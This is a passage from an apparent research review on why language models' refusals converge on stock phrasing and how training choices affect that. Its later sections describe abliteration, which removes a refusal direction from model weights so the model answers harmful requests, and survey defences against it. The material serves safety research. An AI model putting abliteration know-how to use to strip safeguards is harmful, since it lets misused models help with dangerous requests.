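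The base model's preferences could matter more when the training examples are varied. If one matching example is enough to strengthen the base model's most likely phrase, a model trained on a mixed set of refusals might still tend to use that phrase. The most likely phrase also differs between base models, so pretraining could account for some of the differences between developers. This is speculative, since the experiments covered only metaphors. On 60 harmful prompts, Labunets found little refusal in the base version of a small OLMo 2 model, while the SFT version refused nearly all of them. A base model that seldom refuses could still have a most likely refusal phrase, but finding it would take prompts that make the model refuse.

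Other experiments suggest that the examples play a larger role. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models write stories and used another model to label features such as genre and location. The better a model fitted the SFT data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples narrowed them further. They attribute this to the examples covering fewer kinds of content than the pretraining text. A model that imitates such examples more accurately also reproduces their narrower range of content.

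If so, broader examples should have the opposite effect, and Skobelev and colleagues found that they can. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two replies sampled for the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p it is C(p) = Σ p(y)². If q is the model that SFT produces from data with distribution p, then averaged over many training runs:

C(q) − C(p) = variance + squared bias + 2 · Σ p(y) · b(y)

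Here b(y) is the average error in the model's probability for reply y. The squared bias is the sum of b(y)² over all replies, and the variance measures how much the probabilities differ between runs. Neither term can be negative, so both push the model to be more uniform than the data, but the last term can outweigh them.

Suppose the example refusals use phrases A and B equally often, giving a collision probability of 0.50. If half the training runs produce a 70:30 split and the other half 30:70, there is no bias on average, but every model has a collision probability of 0.58. If the examples instead use A 90% of the time and every run produces an 80:20 split, the examples have a collision probability of 0.82 and the models 0.68. Imperfect learning makes the models more uniform than their examples in the first case and more varied in the second, so a model trained on stock refusals could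 well vary its wording more than its training data do.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of KL(p || q), the forward KL that SFT minimises. If that KL is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. In their experiments on survey answers, three of four small models began with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human data, and with enough examples all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, the models began between 0.74 and 1.64 times the human level, and fine-tuning brought them closer to it from both sides. The data view therefore predicts that after SFT on enough examples, a model's refusals will be about as varied as the examples.

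### Openings in the data and in the model

Stock wording is easy to find in some safety data, such as the boilerplate refusals used in *Refuse without Refusal*. The Instruct SFT mix for Olmo 3 includes replies by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and if some of them are refusals, OpenAI's stock wording could pass to another developer's model. Refusals in WildJailbreak, the safety dataset Labunets examined, have more varied openings, beginning with at least 16 different tokens.

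The main evidence against this view is Labunets's comparison of this dataset with the final Instruct version of OLMo 2 1B. Labunets chose nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The example refusals all began with the same token in the first set, but with 16 different tokens in the last. The openings of the model's own refusals of the same prompts stayed much less varied.

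So the model does not reproduce the opening that the dataset pairs with each prompt. Training may have destroyed variety that the examples contained, but the way Labunets selected the prompts could also explain the result. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 refusals, of which 90% begin with "I" and the rest with 15 other tokens. Labunets's measure, 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, is 1.11 for the whole dataset. Choosing five refusals with each opening gives a set of 80 for which the measure is 16. A model that had learned the overall proportions perfectly, but not which prompts go with which openings, would begin about 90% of its refusals of those 80 prompts with "I". It would seem to have lost nearly all the variety in the examples, although it matched the dataset as a whole.

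The method of choosing tokens could also create a gap. If the examples for some kind of request begin with "I" 30% of the time and with each of seven other tokens 10% of the time, a model that learned these proportions would vary its openings when sampled at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it would begin every refusal with "I". The stock opening would then result from greedy decoding amplifying a modest preference in the examples, even if there was no fault in training.

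The rest of the training could also explain the difference. WildJailbreak may not be a model's only source of refusals, and if the other examples mostly begin with "I", imitating the whole mix would favour "I" too. Labunets also compared the model's openings with the data after DPO and reinforcement learning, so the squeezing effect or a reward for one style could have narrowed a range of openings that survived SFT. The first token is also a limited guide to the whole phrase. Refusals that begin "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "I" may all go on to "can't help with that", so WildJailbreak could contain more stock wording than its openings suggest.

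The Allen Institute has released versions of this model from every stage of training, and Labunets used them to study how it represents refusal internally. Sampling refusals from each version at temperature 1 and comparing them with all the refusals in the SFT mix could help separate the explanations. If the model's refusals were already as uniform as the examples right after SFT and changed little afterwards, the data view would be right about this model. If they were varied after SFT and uniform after DPO, the examples could not be the main cause.

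## Whether forward KL or diversity terms bring varied refusals back

Each explanation of stock refusals implies a different remedy. If the optimiser narrows the wording, another divergence or algorithm should keep refusals varied, even with the same reward and example replies. If the reward favours one phrase, changing the divergence should do little until someone changes the reward. If the phrase comes from the example refusals, developers need more varied examples, and keeping the model close to what it learned from the old ones will only preserve the phrase.

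Some remedies are poor tests of these predictions because they push a model towards rare replies, which can restore variety whatever caused the narrowing. The trials of these remedies also used stories, invented characters, general chat, database queries and mathematics, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference.

### What a forward KL penalty preserves

Replacing the usual penalty with the forward KL penalty, KL(π₀ || π), affects safety very differently from minimising the forward KL to the target, KL(T || π).

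The forward penalty leads to the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived:

π*(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective. This requires r(y) + β · π₀(y)/π(y) to be the same for every reply, and Λ is that common value. For each β, only one Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is always above the highest reward. When β is large, Λ is far above all the rewards, so the differences between them hardly matter and the policy stays near the reference model. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward, so the denominator Λ − r(y) becomes tiny for the best-rewarded reply, which takes most of the probability.

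The model in the earlier example gives refusals A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and complies half the time. The reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. At β = 0.1 with no bonus, Λ is 1.0525. The table compares the two penalties, with the shares of A, B and C taken among refusals only. All the inputs are invented, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Bonus for A | Penalty | β | Compliance | A | B | C |
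|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.005% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| None | Forward KL | 0.1 | 4.8% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.2 | Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.001% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.2 | Forward KL | 0.1 | 4.1% | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.2 | Forward KL | 0.000023 | 0.001% | 99.998% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

When the rewards are equal, both penalties keep the refusals in their original ratio, and the only difference is that the model complies about a thousand times as often under forward KL. When A has a bonus, forward KL reduces its share by just one percentage point. If the developer lowers β until compliance is as rare as under reverse KL (last row), refusal A replaces the others almost completely.

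Forward KL keeps some probability on the harmful answer because the reference model gives that answer some probability too. In this example, halving the probability of compliance always adds about 0.035 to the penalty, however rare compliance already is. The reward rises by only half the remaining probability, so below about 7%, another halving adds more to the penalty than to the reward. Under reverse KL, eliminating compliance entirely adds only 0.07 to the penalty.

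A safer reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reference model complies 2% of the time, the forward KL optimum at β = 0.1 still complies 0.18% of the time, compared with about one reply in a million under reverse KL. Raising the reward for refusing doesn't help much. In the example without a bonus, a developer would have to raise that reward from 1 to about 1,100 to make compliance as rare as under reverse KL.

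### Forward KL in DPO

In 2023, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues generalised DPO to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which includes both directions of KL. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that reverse KL gave the best accuracy and the worst diversity, while forward KL gave the best diversity but lower accuracy.

The choice of penalty changes the formula for the reward that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. Apart from a constant that cancels within each pair, the two versions are:

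Reverse KL: β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Forward KL: −β · π₀(y) / π(y)

The forward-KL version of DPO stops pushing down the probability of rejected replies much sooner than ordinary DPO, whose push fades slowly. With β = 0.1 and the preferred reply's probability unchanged, the forward-KL version pushes harder than ordinary DPO at first, but its push falls to about 1% of its initial strength once the rejected reply has become 100 times less likely.

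Forward KL could preserve variety by limiting the squeezing effect. If so, better diversity under forward KL would support one version of the optimiser explanation, but it wouldn't show that mode-seeking causes the uniform wording. The drawback for refusals is that training would largely stop lowering the probability of a compliant reply while it was still about a hundredth of its original value.

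*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* tried this family as a baseline, moving in steps from reverse to forward KL. It stopped at forward KL because replies beyond that were incoherent.

### Imitating good replies

Minimising the forward KL to the target does not preserve the harmful answer, as long as the target gives compliance almost no probability. If a judge checks only whether the model refused, the natural target is Dymetman's filtered model, which never complies. The reverse KL to this target is infinite for any policy that gives compliance nonzero probability, as every ordinary language model does. The forward KL is finite, so training can minimise it.

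A simple way to do so is to sample replies from the reference model, discard the compliant ones and fine-tune on the rest. In the A/B/C example, 1,000 samples would contain about 300 copies of A, 150 of B and 50 of C, and the model would learn to use them in that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, two methods that fine-tune on high-reward samples, as approximations of this kind.

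Even so, minimising forward KL may select a less safe policy when the model cannot fit the target exactly. Dymetman compares several policies for a toy problem with three valid replies, which the filtered model gives in the ratio 20:44:36. A varied policy keeps this ratio but gives an invalid reply 7% of the time. A narrow policy is invalid only 2% of the time but gives a single reply in 88% of cases. Forward KL from the filtered model is much lower for the varied policy (0.07) than for the narrow one (0.91), but the KL-penalised objective ranks the narrow policy higher once β is below about 0.06. If the valid replies were refusals, the varied policy would comply three and a half times as often as the narrow one.

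The method in *The Choice of Divergence* rehearses only checked answers, which makes it closer to imitation than to a penalty on every reply. Li, Zhou and colleagues aim to preserve the diversity of correct solutions but not the noise of incorrect ones. The equivalent for refusals would be to rehearse the SFT model's own refusals of prompts it already refuses reliably, so that training would not preserve its compliant replies.

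They also varied the amount of rehearsal in a version of the method based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To do this, they changed how many of the original model's eight attempts at a question had to be correct. The table shows the share of test questions the trained models answered correctly in a single attempt and at least once in 16 attempts.

| Correct attempts needed for rehearsal | Questions rehearsed | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts |
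|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal (GRPO) | 0 | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| 8 of 8 | 692 | 61.4% | 73.5% | 87.2% |
| 6 of 8 | 2,248 | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |
| 5 of 8 | 3,175 | 60.2% | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| All questions | 8,958 | 57.4% | 76.6% | 90.3% |

Rehearsing 692 questions, 8% of the data, recovered most of what GRPO had lost and also improved single-attempt accuracy. Rehearsing all the data gave the best results over 16 attempts, but single-attempt accuracy fell below GRPO's. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model could copy the stored answers to hard questions instead of learning to solve them.

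A model that refuses most harmful prompts after SFT would supply plenty of refusals to rehearse, but rehearsal can only preserve the variety that remains after SFT. If the SFT model nearly always uses one phrase, rehearsing its refusals will teach that phrase again.

DMPO, the method of Li, Li and colleagues, can have an effect even when all eight replies in a group are refusals with the same reward, whereas GRPO cannot. It gives each reply a target share of one eighth, which raises the less likely refusals relative to the more likely ones. However, it does not do this for a phrase that has stopped appearing in the samples.

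DMPO's target also always gives a compliant reply a share above zero. If one reply in a group of eight complies, its share is 5% when the target's temperature, α, is 1, and 0.0006% when α is 0.1. A developer could therefore make the target safe, but only by choosing a low enough α.

### Conflicting results in mathematics

Li, Zhou and colleagues also trained models on mathematics and measured the share of problems solved over several attempts, averaged over seven benchmarks. The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 55.1% before training, 54.4% after training with forward KL and 49.6% after training with reverse KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average was 65.4% before training, 70.4% with forward KL and 68.0% with reverse KL.

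In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reverse KL did better on five of six benchmarks. The model trained with reverse KL solved an average of 52.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 47.8% for forward KL and 49.5% for GRPO without a KL term. The researchers suggest that forward KL kept the model's choices more random than is useful in mathematics.

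These two studies used forward KL differently. Yao and colleagues penalise departures from the reference model on every question, whether its answers are right or wrong. They also penalise each token for later departures in the reply, since an early word affects the rest. Li, Zhou and colleagues rehearse only checked answers. A penalty that preserves wrong answers in mathematics is like one that preserves compliance in the A/B/C example, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

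The difference in models could also matter, as could details of the calculation. When Yao and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the average penalty, reverse KL's lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5, mainly because the reverse KL runs got worse. Neither study isolates the effect of the KL's direction, which a test of the mode-seeking argument would need to do.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

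The usual KL penalty combines two pressures. It favours replies that are likely under the reference model, and it favours spreading probability widely, which raises the policy's entropy. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives each pressure its own weight:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀(y) over the policy's replies. The optimum is:

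π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y) / α)

Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary objective. Raising α flattens the distribution over whole replies, whereas raising the sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next token and can turn a sentence into nonsense partway through.

According to the paper, the ordinary KL penalty exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose the reference model gives refusals A and B equally often and 55% of raters prefer A. At β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum gives A in 88% of cases. With α = 1, that share would be 55%.

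For harmful requests, matching the raters' preferences so closely would be a mistake. With α = 1, and ignoring the reference model's influence, the model would comply about 5% of the time if one rater in 20 preferred a compliant reply to a refusal. The researchers found that values of α between β and 1 worked best. They note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this disagreement was probably noise.

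In the A/B/C example with a bonus of 0.2 for A, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 0.2 reduces A's share of refusals from 92% to 71%. Compliance rises from 0.001% to 0.23% because the extra entropy benefits every reply, but the developer can offset this by raising the reward for refusing from 1 to 2. With the bonus unchanged, that lowers compliance to 0.002% and leaves A at 71%. Extra entropy can therefore make the wording more varied without making the model much less safe, so long as the reward for refusing also grows. Under a forward KL penalty, the same increase in reward would only cut compliance roughly in half.

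In the chat trial, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature. The diversity measures concern meaning, viewpoint and content, so they are not designed to detect a recurring phrase.

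In a second trial, the extra variety helped on the hardest school mathematics problems, where the method outperformed DPO by 10% with 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

### Raising the reward for rare refusals

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards so that the target itself becomes varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good replies and picks as an anchor, z, the good reply that is likeliest under the reference model. Every reply above the threshold then gets this reward:

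r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

A good reply gets a larger addition to its reward the less likely it was under the reference model. In the formula for the target, this addition exactly cancels the reply's lower starting probability, so all good replies become equally likely. With a threshold of 1, no bonus and β = 0.1, refusal A keeps a reward of 1, B gets 1.07 and C gets 1.18. Each then makes up a third of refusals, and compliance falls to about one reply in 40,000. If A has a bonus of 0.2, each still makes up a third, because the new rewards replace the old ones.

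MARA could therefore correct both a biased reward and an uneven set of example refusals, which makes it an attractive remedy. But its success would not show which of the two had caused the uniform wording.

For tasks without a clear right answer, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards. If the reward model prefers curt refusals, that threshold might admit only those. In the example, when A has the bonus, a threshold of 1.1 would admit only A, and A would keep its 92% share. A pass-or-fail check on whether the model refused would avoid this problem.

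The formula also treats every distinct reply as a separate option. At β = 0.1, a refusal with a probability of one in a billion gets 1.84 more reward than one with a probability of one in ten. That difference is larger than the whole reward for refusing. Long replies nearly always have tiny probabilities, so MARA might favour long or clumsy refusals if the judge accepts them.

In the random-number task where ordinary training settled on 1 or 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. The next table shows the Qwen model's score from a reward model not used in training and two measures of diversity. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO, and they added MARA to an algorithm of that type.

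| Training | Reward | Variety of n-grams | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

MARA increased the variety of wording but not of meaning, which would suit refusals well. However, its gain over RLOO was modest, and GRPO and RLOO also increased the variety of wording.

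Counting distinct outputs can overstate variety. In a drug-discovery trial, MARA raised the number of high-reward molecules on one task from 6,569 to 6,834, but a measure of how many structurally different groups they covered fell from 67 to 59. A model could likewise produce more distinct refusals that are all close variants of one another.

### Choosing rare replies as the preferred ones

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. It samples several replies to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the rarest high-scoring reply as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring reply as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by a reply's probability under the model, by how infrequent its words are, or by another language model's rating.

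In one trial, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers sampled 10,000 replies from each trained model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid replies. When both methods used fresh samples during training, the average over the three attributes was 8.5% for DPO and 54.1% for DivPO. Almost all the replies from both models were valid.

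The original model scored 24.1%, so DivPO made the model far more varied than it was originally, rather than only undoing the narrowing that DPO causes.

DivPO's diversity gains were smaller when the trained model produced less of the output. When models listed five keywords for a story, one setting of DivPO gave 74.6% more diversity than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. When the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from those DivPO keywords, the stories contained only 15% more distinct words than stories based on DPO's keywords.

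DivPO could make models refuse less often. In the trial with invented people, every valid reply had the same reward, so Lanchantin and colleagues paired a rare valid reply with a common valid one. For refusals, this would mean preferring a rare refusal to a common refusal of the same request, and in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO on pairs of refusals made models refuse less. That effect came mainly from pairs of similar replies, so it may be weaker for pairs chosen for their difference. Lanchantin and colleagues also included pairs of valid and invalid replies to protect quality, and a developer would presumably need many pairs of refusals and compliant replies for the same reason.

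Measuring rarity separately for each prompt could also replace one stock phrase with another. A phrase that is rare among refusals of one request may be rare among refusals of every request, and if DivPO selects it each time, it may become common across all of them. Counting phrases across the whole set of harmful prompts would guard against this.

### A trial on refusals

A trial that could separate the explanations would vary the example refusals, the reward and the penalty independently. Researchers could train one SFT model on varied refusals and another on a single stock phrase. They would then continue training each model with a reward that is either equal for all refusals or slightly higher for one style, and with reverse KL, forward KL or no KL term. The explanations make different predictions in three of the cases:

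| Example refusals | Reward | If the optimiser is the main cause | If the reward is | If the examples are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Equal | One phrase takes over, depending on the algorithm and penalty | Refusals stay varied | Refusals stay varied |
| Varied | Bonus for one style | One phrase takes over, not always in the favoured style | The favoured style takes over under either KL | Refusals stay varied |
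| One stock phrase | Bonus for another style | The stock phrase survives | The favoured style replaces it | The stock phrase survives |

The experiments by Mu and colleagues already support the reward explanation in the last case, since a helpfulness reward removed the form of refusal the model had learned in SFT. But they did not measure how varied the wording was or compare penalties.

The researchers would need to sample many replies to each prompt at temperature 1, remove the compliant ones, and measure how often the most common phrase occurs within each prompt and across prompts. They would also need to compare penalties at the same rate of compliance, adjusting β separately for each. At equal β, a forward KL run might look more varied only because it had stayed closer to the SFT model, and it might also answer more of the harmful requests.

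## Whether varied wording makes refusals harder to remove

Training a model on varied example refusals might make its refusals harder to remove as well as less repetitive. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), anyone can edit them, and so can a thief who copies the weights of a private model. A small edit can stop many models from refusing, and some researchers suspect that it works so well partly because refusals are so alike.

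### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where harmful requests tend to lie to one side of harmless ones. The refusal direction is a direction in this space that largely determines whether the model refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing this one direction made the chat models it covers answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

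Researchers disagree about whether refusal has only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals over safety, lack of ability and unclear requests, and finds a different direction for each. Even if a model has several directions, the others may not preserve refusal when one is removed. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested four models on 200 harmful prompts. The models normally gave harmful answers to 1% to 2.5% of the prompts, but with a single direction removed they did so for 60% to 92%. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because they comply when one part of the refusal mechanism fails.

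### How repeated openings could concentrate refusal

Labunets proposes that this weakness comes from the first words of the example refusals. During SFT, each example raises the probability of its first token by moving the model's internal state towards that token's vector and away from the vectors of the tokens the model had expected.

If every example refusal begins with "I", every update pushes the model toward that opening, whether the request was about fraud or explosives. These updates are nearly parallel, so they add up to one large change that refusals on every topic come to depend on. If the openings differ, the updates point in different directions, and removing any one direction should weaken refusals less.

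Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which indicates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spans. It is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Stable rank is 1 for parallel vectors and 16 for sixteen perpendicular vectors of equal length.

A lemma gives the stable rank of the first-token targets. Write each target as a vector with a 1 for the refusal's first token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. For N refusals, the squared lengths add up to N. Vectors for different tokens are perpendicular, so the direction that accounts for the most is that of the commonest token, and it accounts for exactly as many refusals as begin with that token. Therefore:

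Stable rank = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest first token)

| First tokens of 80 refusals | Count of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 80 | 1 |
| 60 "I", the rest all different | 60 | 1.33 |
| 20 "I", the rest all different | 20 | 4 |
| 16 openings, five refusals each | 5 | 16 |

The stable rank depends only on how often the most common opening appears. In the second row, the other 20 refusals use 20 different openings, but the stable rank would be the same if they all began with "Sorry". Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset full of "I can't" would therefore raise the stable rank very little.

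The model's updates can be much less varied than the examples the lemma describes. Suppose that before training the model begins every reply with "Sure", and that all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each update then pushes the state away from "Sure" and towards the refusal's opening, and the push away from "Sure" is the same for every example. With m equally common openings, the updates have a stable rank of 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 for one opening, 1.88 for 16, and always below 2.

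Labunets measured a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B. At the last layer, the stable rank of the gradients soon levelled off as the number of openings grew. But it was about twice as high in the middle layers, where the refusal direction has the most influence in this model.

### Tests on a small OLMo 2 model

Labunets looked for a refusal direction in the released versions of the model. The base version had no direction whose removal mattered. The SFT version had one, and that direction stayed much the same in all later versions, which is consistent with it forming during SFT. Removing the direction eliminated more refusals after DPO than after SFT, although the stable rank of the model's refusal activations had hardly changed. Something other than stable rank must also affect how easily refusals can be removed.

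Labunets also removed the direction on the nine sets of harmful prompts chosen by how their example refusals begin. Harmful answers rose less, and refusals fell slightly less, on the sets with more varied refusals. But the model was the same for every set, so the prompts themselves could explain the difference. A set chosen for varied refusals may also contain more varied requests.

The fine-tuning experiment is a better test because it changes the refusals but keeps the prompts the same. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions that the model did not originally refuse and trained it to refuse them. In separate runs, Labunets split the example refusals about evenly among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. Because 40 is not divisible by 16, the stable rank of the targets in the 16-token run is at most 13.3. Labunets then tested the earliest saved copy from each run that refused at least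 60% of the questions, so that the models refused about equally often before the test. With more first tokens, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank and removing the direction eliminated fewer refusals.

Labunets also followed two of the runs throughout training. Removal lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 (22 of the 40 questions) in the run with 8 openings and at most 0.375 (15 questions) in the run with 16. This seven-question gap is modest, and another training run might widen or close it. In both runs, the loss was greatest around the time the model first reached its highest refusal rate, then shrank as training went on. In the released OLMo 2 models, however, the losses were greater in later versions, so the experiment may not capture what happens in full-scale training.

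The experiment also covered only one billion-parameter model, English prompts and refusals of harmless questions. The derivation covers only SFT and the first token of each reply. Labunets removed a single direction each time, and a mechanism spread over several directions might still fail if someone removed them all. Labunets warns that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

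### When later training wears refusals away

Fine-tuning a safe model on new data, even harmless data, can also weaken or remove its refusals, without anyone looking for a refusal direction. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a formula for how quickly this happens, and uniform wording plays a role there too.

Their formula has two parts. One is the pull of the new data. The other, which they call the rebound force, comes from the model's own current distribution and tends to undo whatever behaviour the model has learned. In the simplest case, which ignores similarities between tokens and between prompts, the rebound force at a given point in the reply is:

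Rebound = −P(refuse) · C(refusals) + P(comply) · C(compliant replies)

Here P is the probability that the reply will end up as a given kind, either refusal or compliance. C is the collision probability, the chance that two replies of that kind continue with the same token. A negative value pushes the model away from refusing.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and C is 0.1 for compliant replies. If 90% of its refusals begin with "I" and the rest with "Sorry", C is 0.82 for refusals and the rebound force is −0.73. If its refusals use ten openings equally often, C is 0.1 and the force is −0.08, about a ninth as strong. Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning experiments with more and less varied data agreed with this prediction. The formula describes small training steps and assumes that examples' influence on one another stays roughly stable, so the ninefold difference is only illustrative.

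Labunets and Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in different ways. In both accounts, the harm comes from one token's large share of the refusals, and adding many rare alternatives would not help.

### Longer refusals that give reasons

Removing the refusal direction is often called abliteration. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic. They trained three models on "extended refusals", which GPT-4o wrote for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason, in that order. The training set also included 5,711 ordinary questions with answers to preserve the models' other skills.

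The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the researchers removed its refusal direction.

| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Extended refusals, before | Extended refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

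These effects are far larger than those in Labunets's experiment, and a second judge model gave similar figures. Before removal, the models with extended refusals scored at most 1.3 points lower than the original models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After removal, they lost more of their other abilities than the original models did. Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and 11% of its replies were no longer coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become entangled with the rest of the model's functions.

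The experiment does not show that varied wording made refusals harder to remove. Extended refusals all follow the same three-part plan, and the example in the paper still contains "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide". The paper also compares the models trained on extended refusals with the original models, not with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals. Training on thousands more harmful prompts might have made refusals harder to remove whatever the replies contained.

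Labunets's hypothesis offers one possible explanation. The first tokens of an extended refusal vary with the topic. A refusal of a question about fake emails begins by describing email spoofing, and one about stolen wallets would begin with something else. Another possibility is that the model starts its reply about to describe a topic, as it would for a harmless question, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts at that point may reveal less about refusal. Consistent with this, the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were closer together in all three models after training on extended refusals, though only barely in the smallest.

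Training on reasons may matter even when the model gives them before it decides. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters in three ways: with ordinary SFT, with SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is harmful before responding, and with ORPO, a form of preference training. In the Llama and Qwen models, the signal along the refusal direction peaked in the middle layers after ordinary SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually across the layers after training on reasons.

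The models with a more evenly spread signal were not the safest against misleading prompts, though. On one set of adversarial prompts, the Llama model trained on reasons gave unsafe answers 45.3% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the ORPO model. Spreading refusal over layers also differs from spreading it over directions, because one direction can run through many layers.

### Sturdier refusals in the same words

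Coalson and Hong made refusals much harder to remove without rewording them. They train the model to refuse while its current refusal direction is switched off, so it has to develop another. They then switch off both directions and train again, for ten rounds in total. The example refusals used in training are the model's own earlier replies, including their stock phrases.

The next table shows how often four models gave harmful answers to 200 prompts after the researchers removed a direction from each model. They located the direction separately in each model, using two methods. The last column shows how many of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the models answered, as a check on false refusals.

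| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, retrained | Harmless questions answered, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% and 63.5% | 1.5% and 0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% and 93% | 0% and 17% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% and 93% | 0% and 1.5% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% and 44% | 0% and 0% | 100% → 76% |

When Coalson and Hong removed all ten of the directions found during training from Llama 3 8B, harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. The figure reached 97% with a variant of the method that switched off only the latest direction in each round. Both versions used refusals with the same wording, so the wording cannot explain the difference.

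New wording even seemed to make Gemma 2 2B less resistant to adversarial prompts when Coalson and Hong trained it on another model's replies instead of its own. They suspect that some of the training went into learning the other model's style. In a test that supplied the first words of a compliant reply, Llama 3 8B, retrained with their method, still gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time. They did not test reasoning models.

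Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, also keep the original wording. They train the model to repeat its earlier refusals while making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. When that direction was removed from Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score was 0.05 with this training and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their comparison of seven defences on eight models also shows that a low harm score can mislead, because a broken model seldom gives harmful answers. When the researchers accounted for the quality of replies, each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. With the method of *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026), which disguises the internal signal, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of only 0.007, but just 17% of its replies addressed the question. Extended refusals were not among the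 seven defences. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested them for coherence but not for false refusals, so the high refusal rates they reported may make the defence look better than it is.

These defences also haven't been shown to hold against a determined opponent. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that plants a false signal, and concludes that repeated attempts to locate the direction remain a problem for every defence it evaluated. For future work, it suggests spreading refusal more widely through the weights.

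### Wording as cause or symptom

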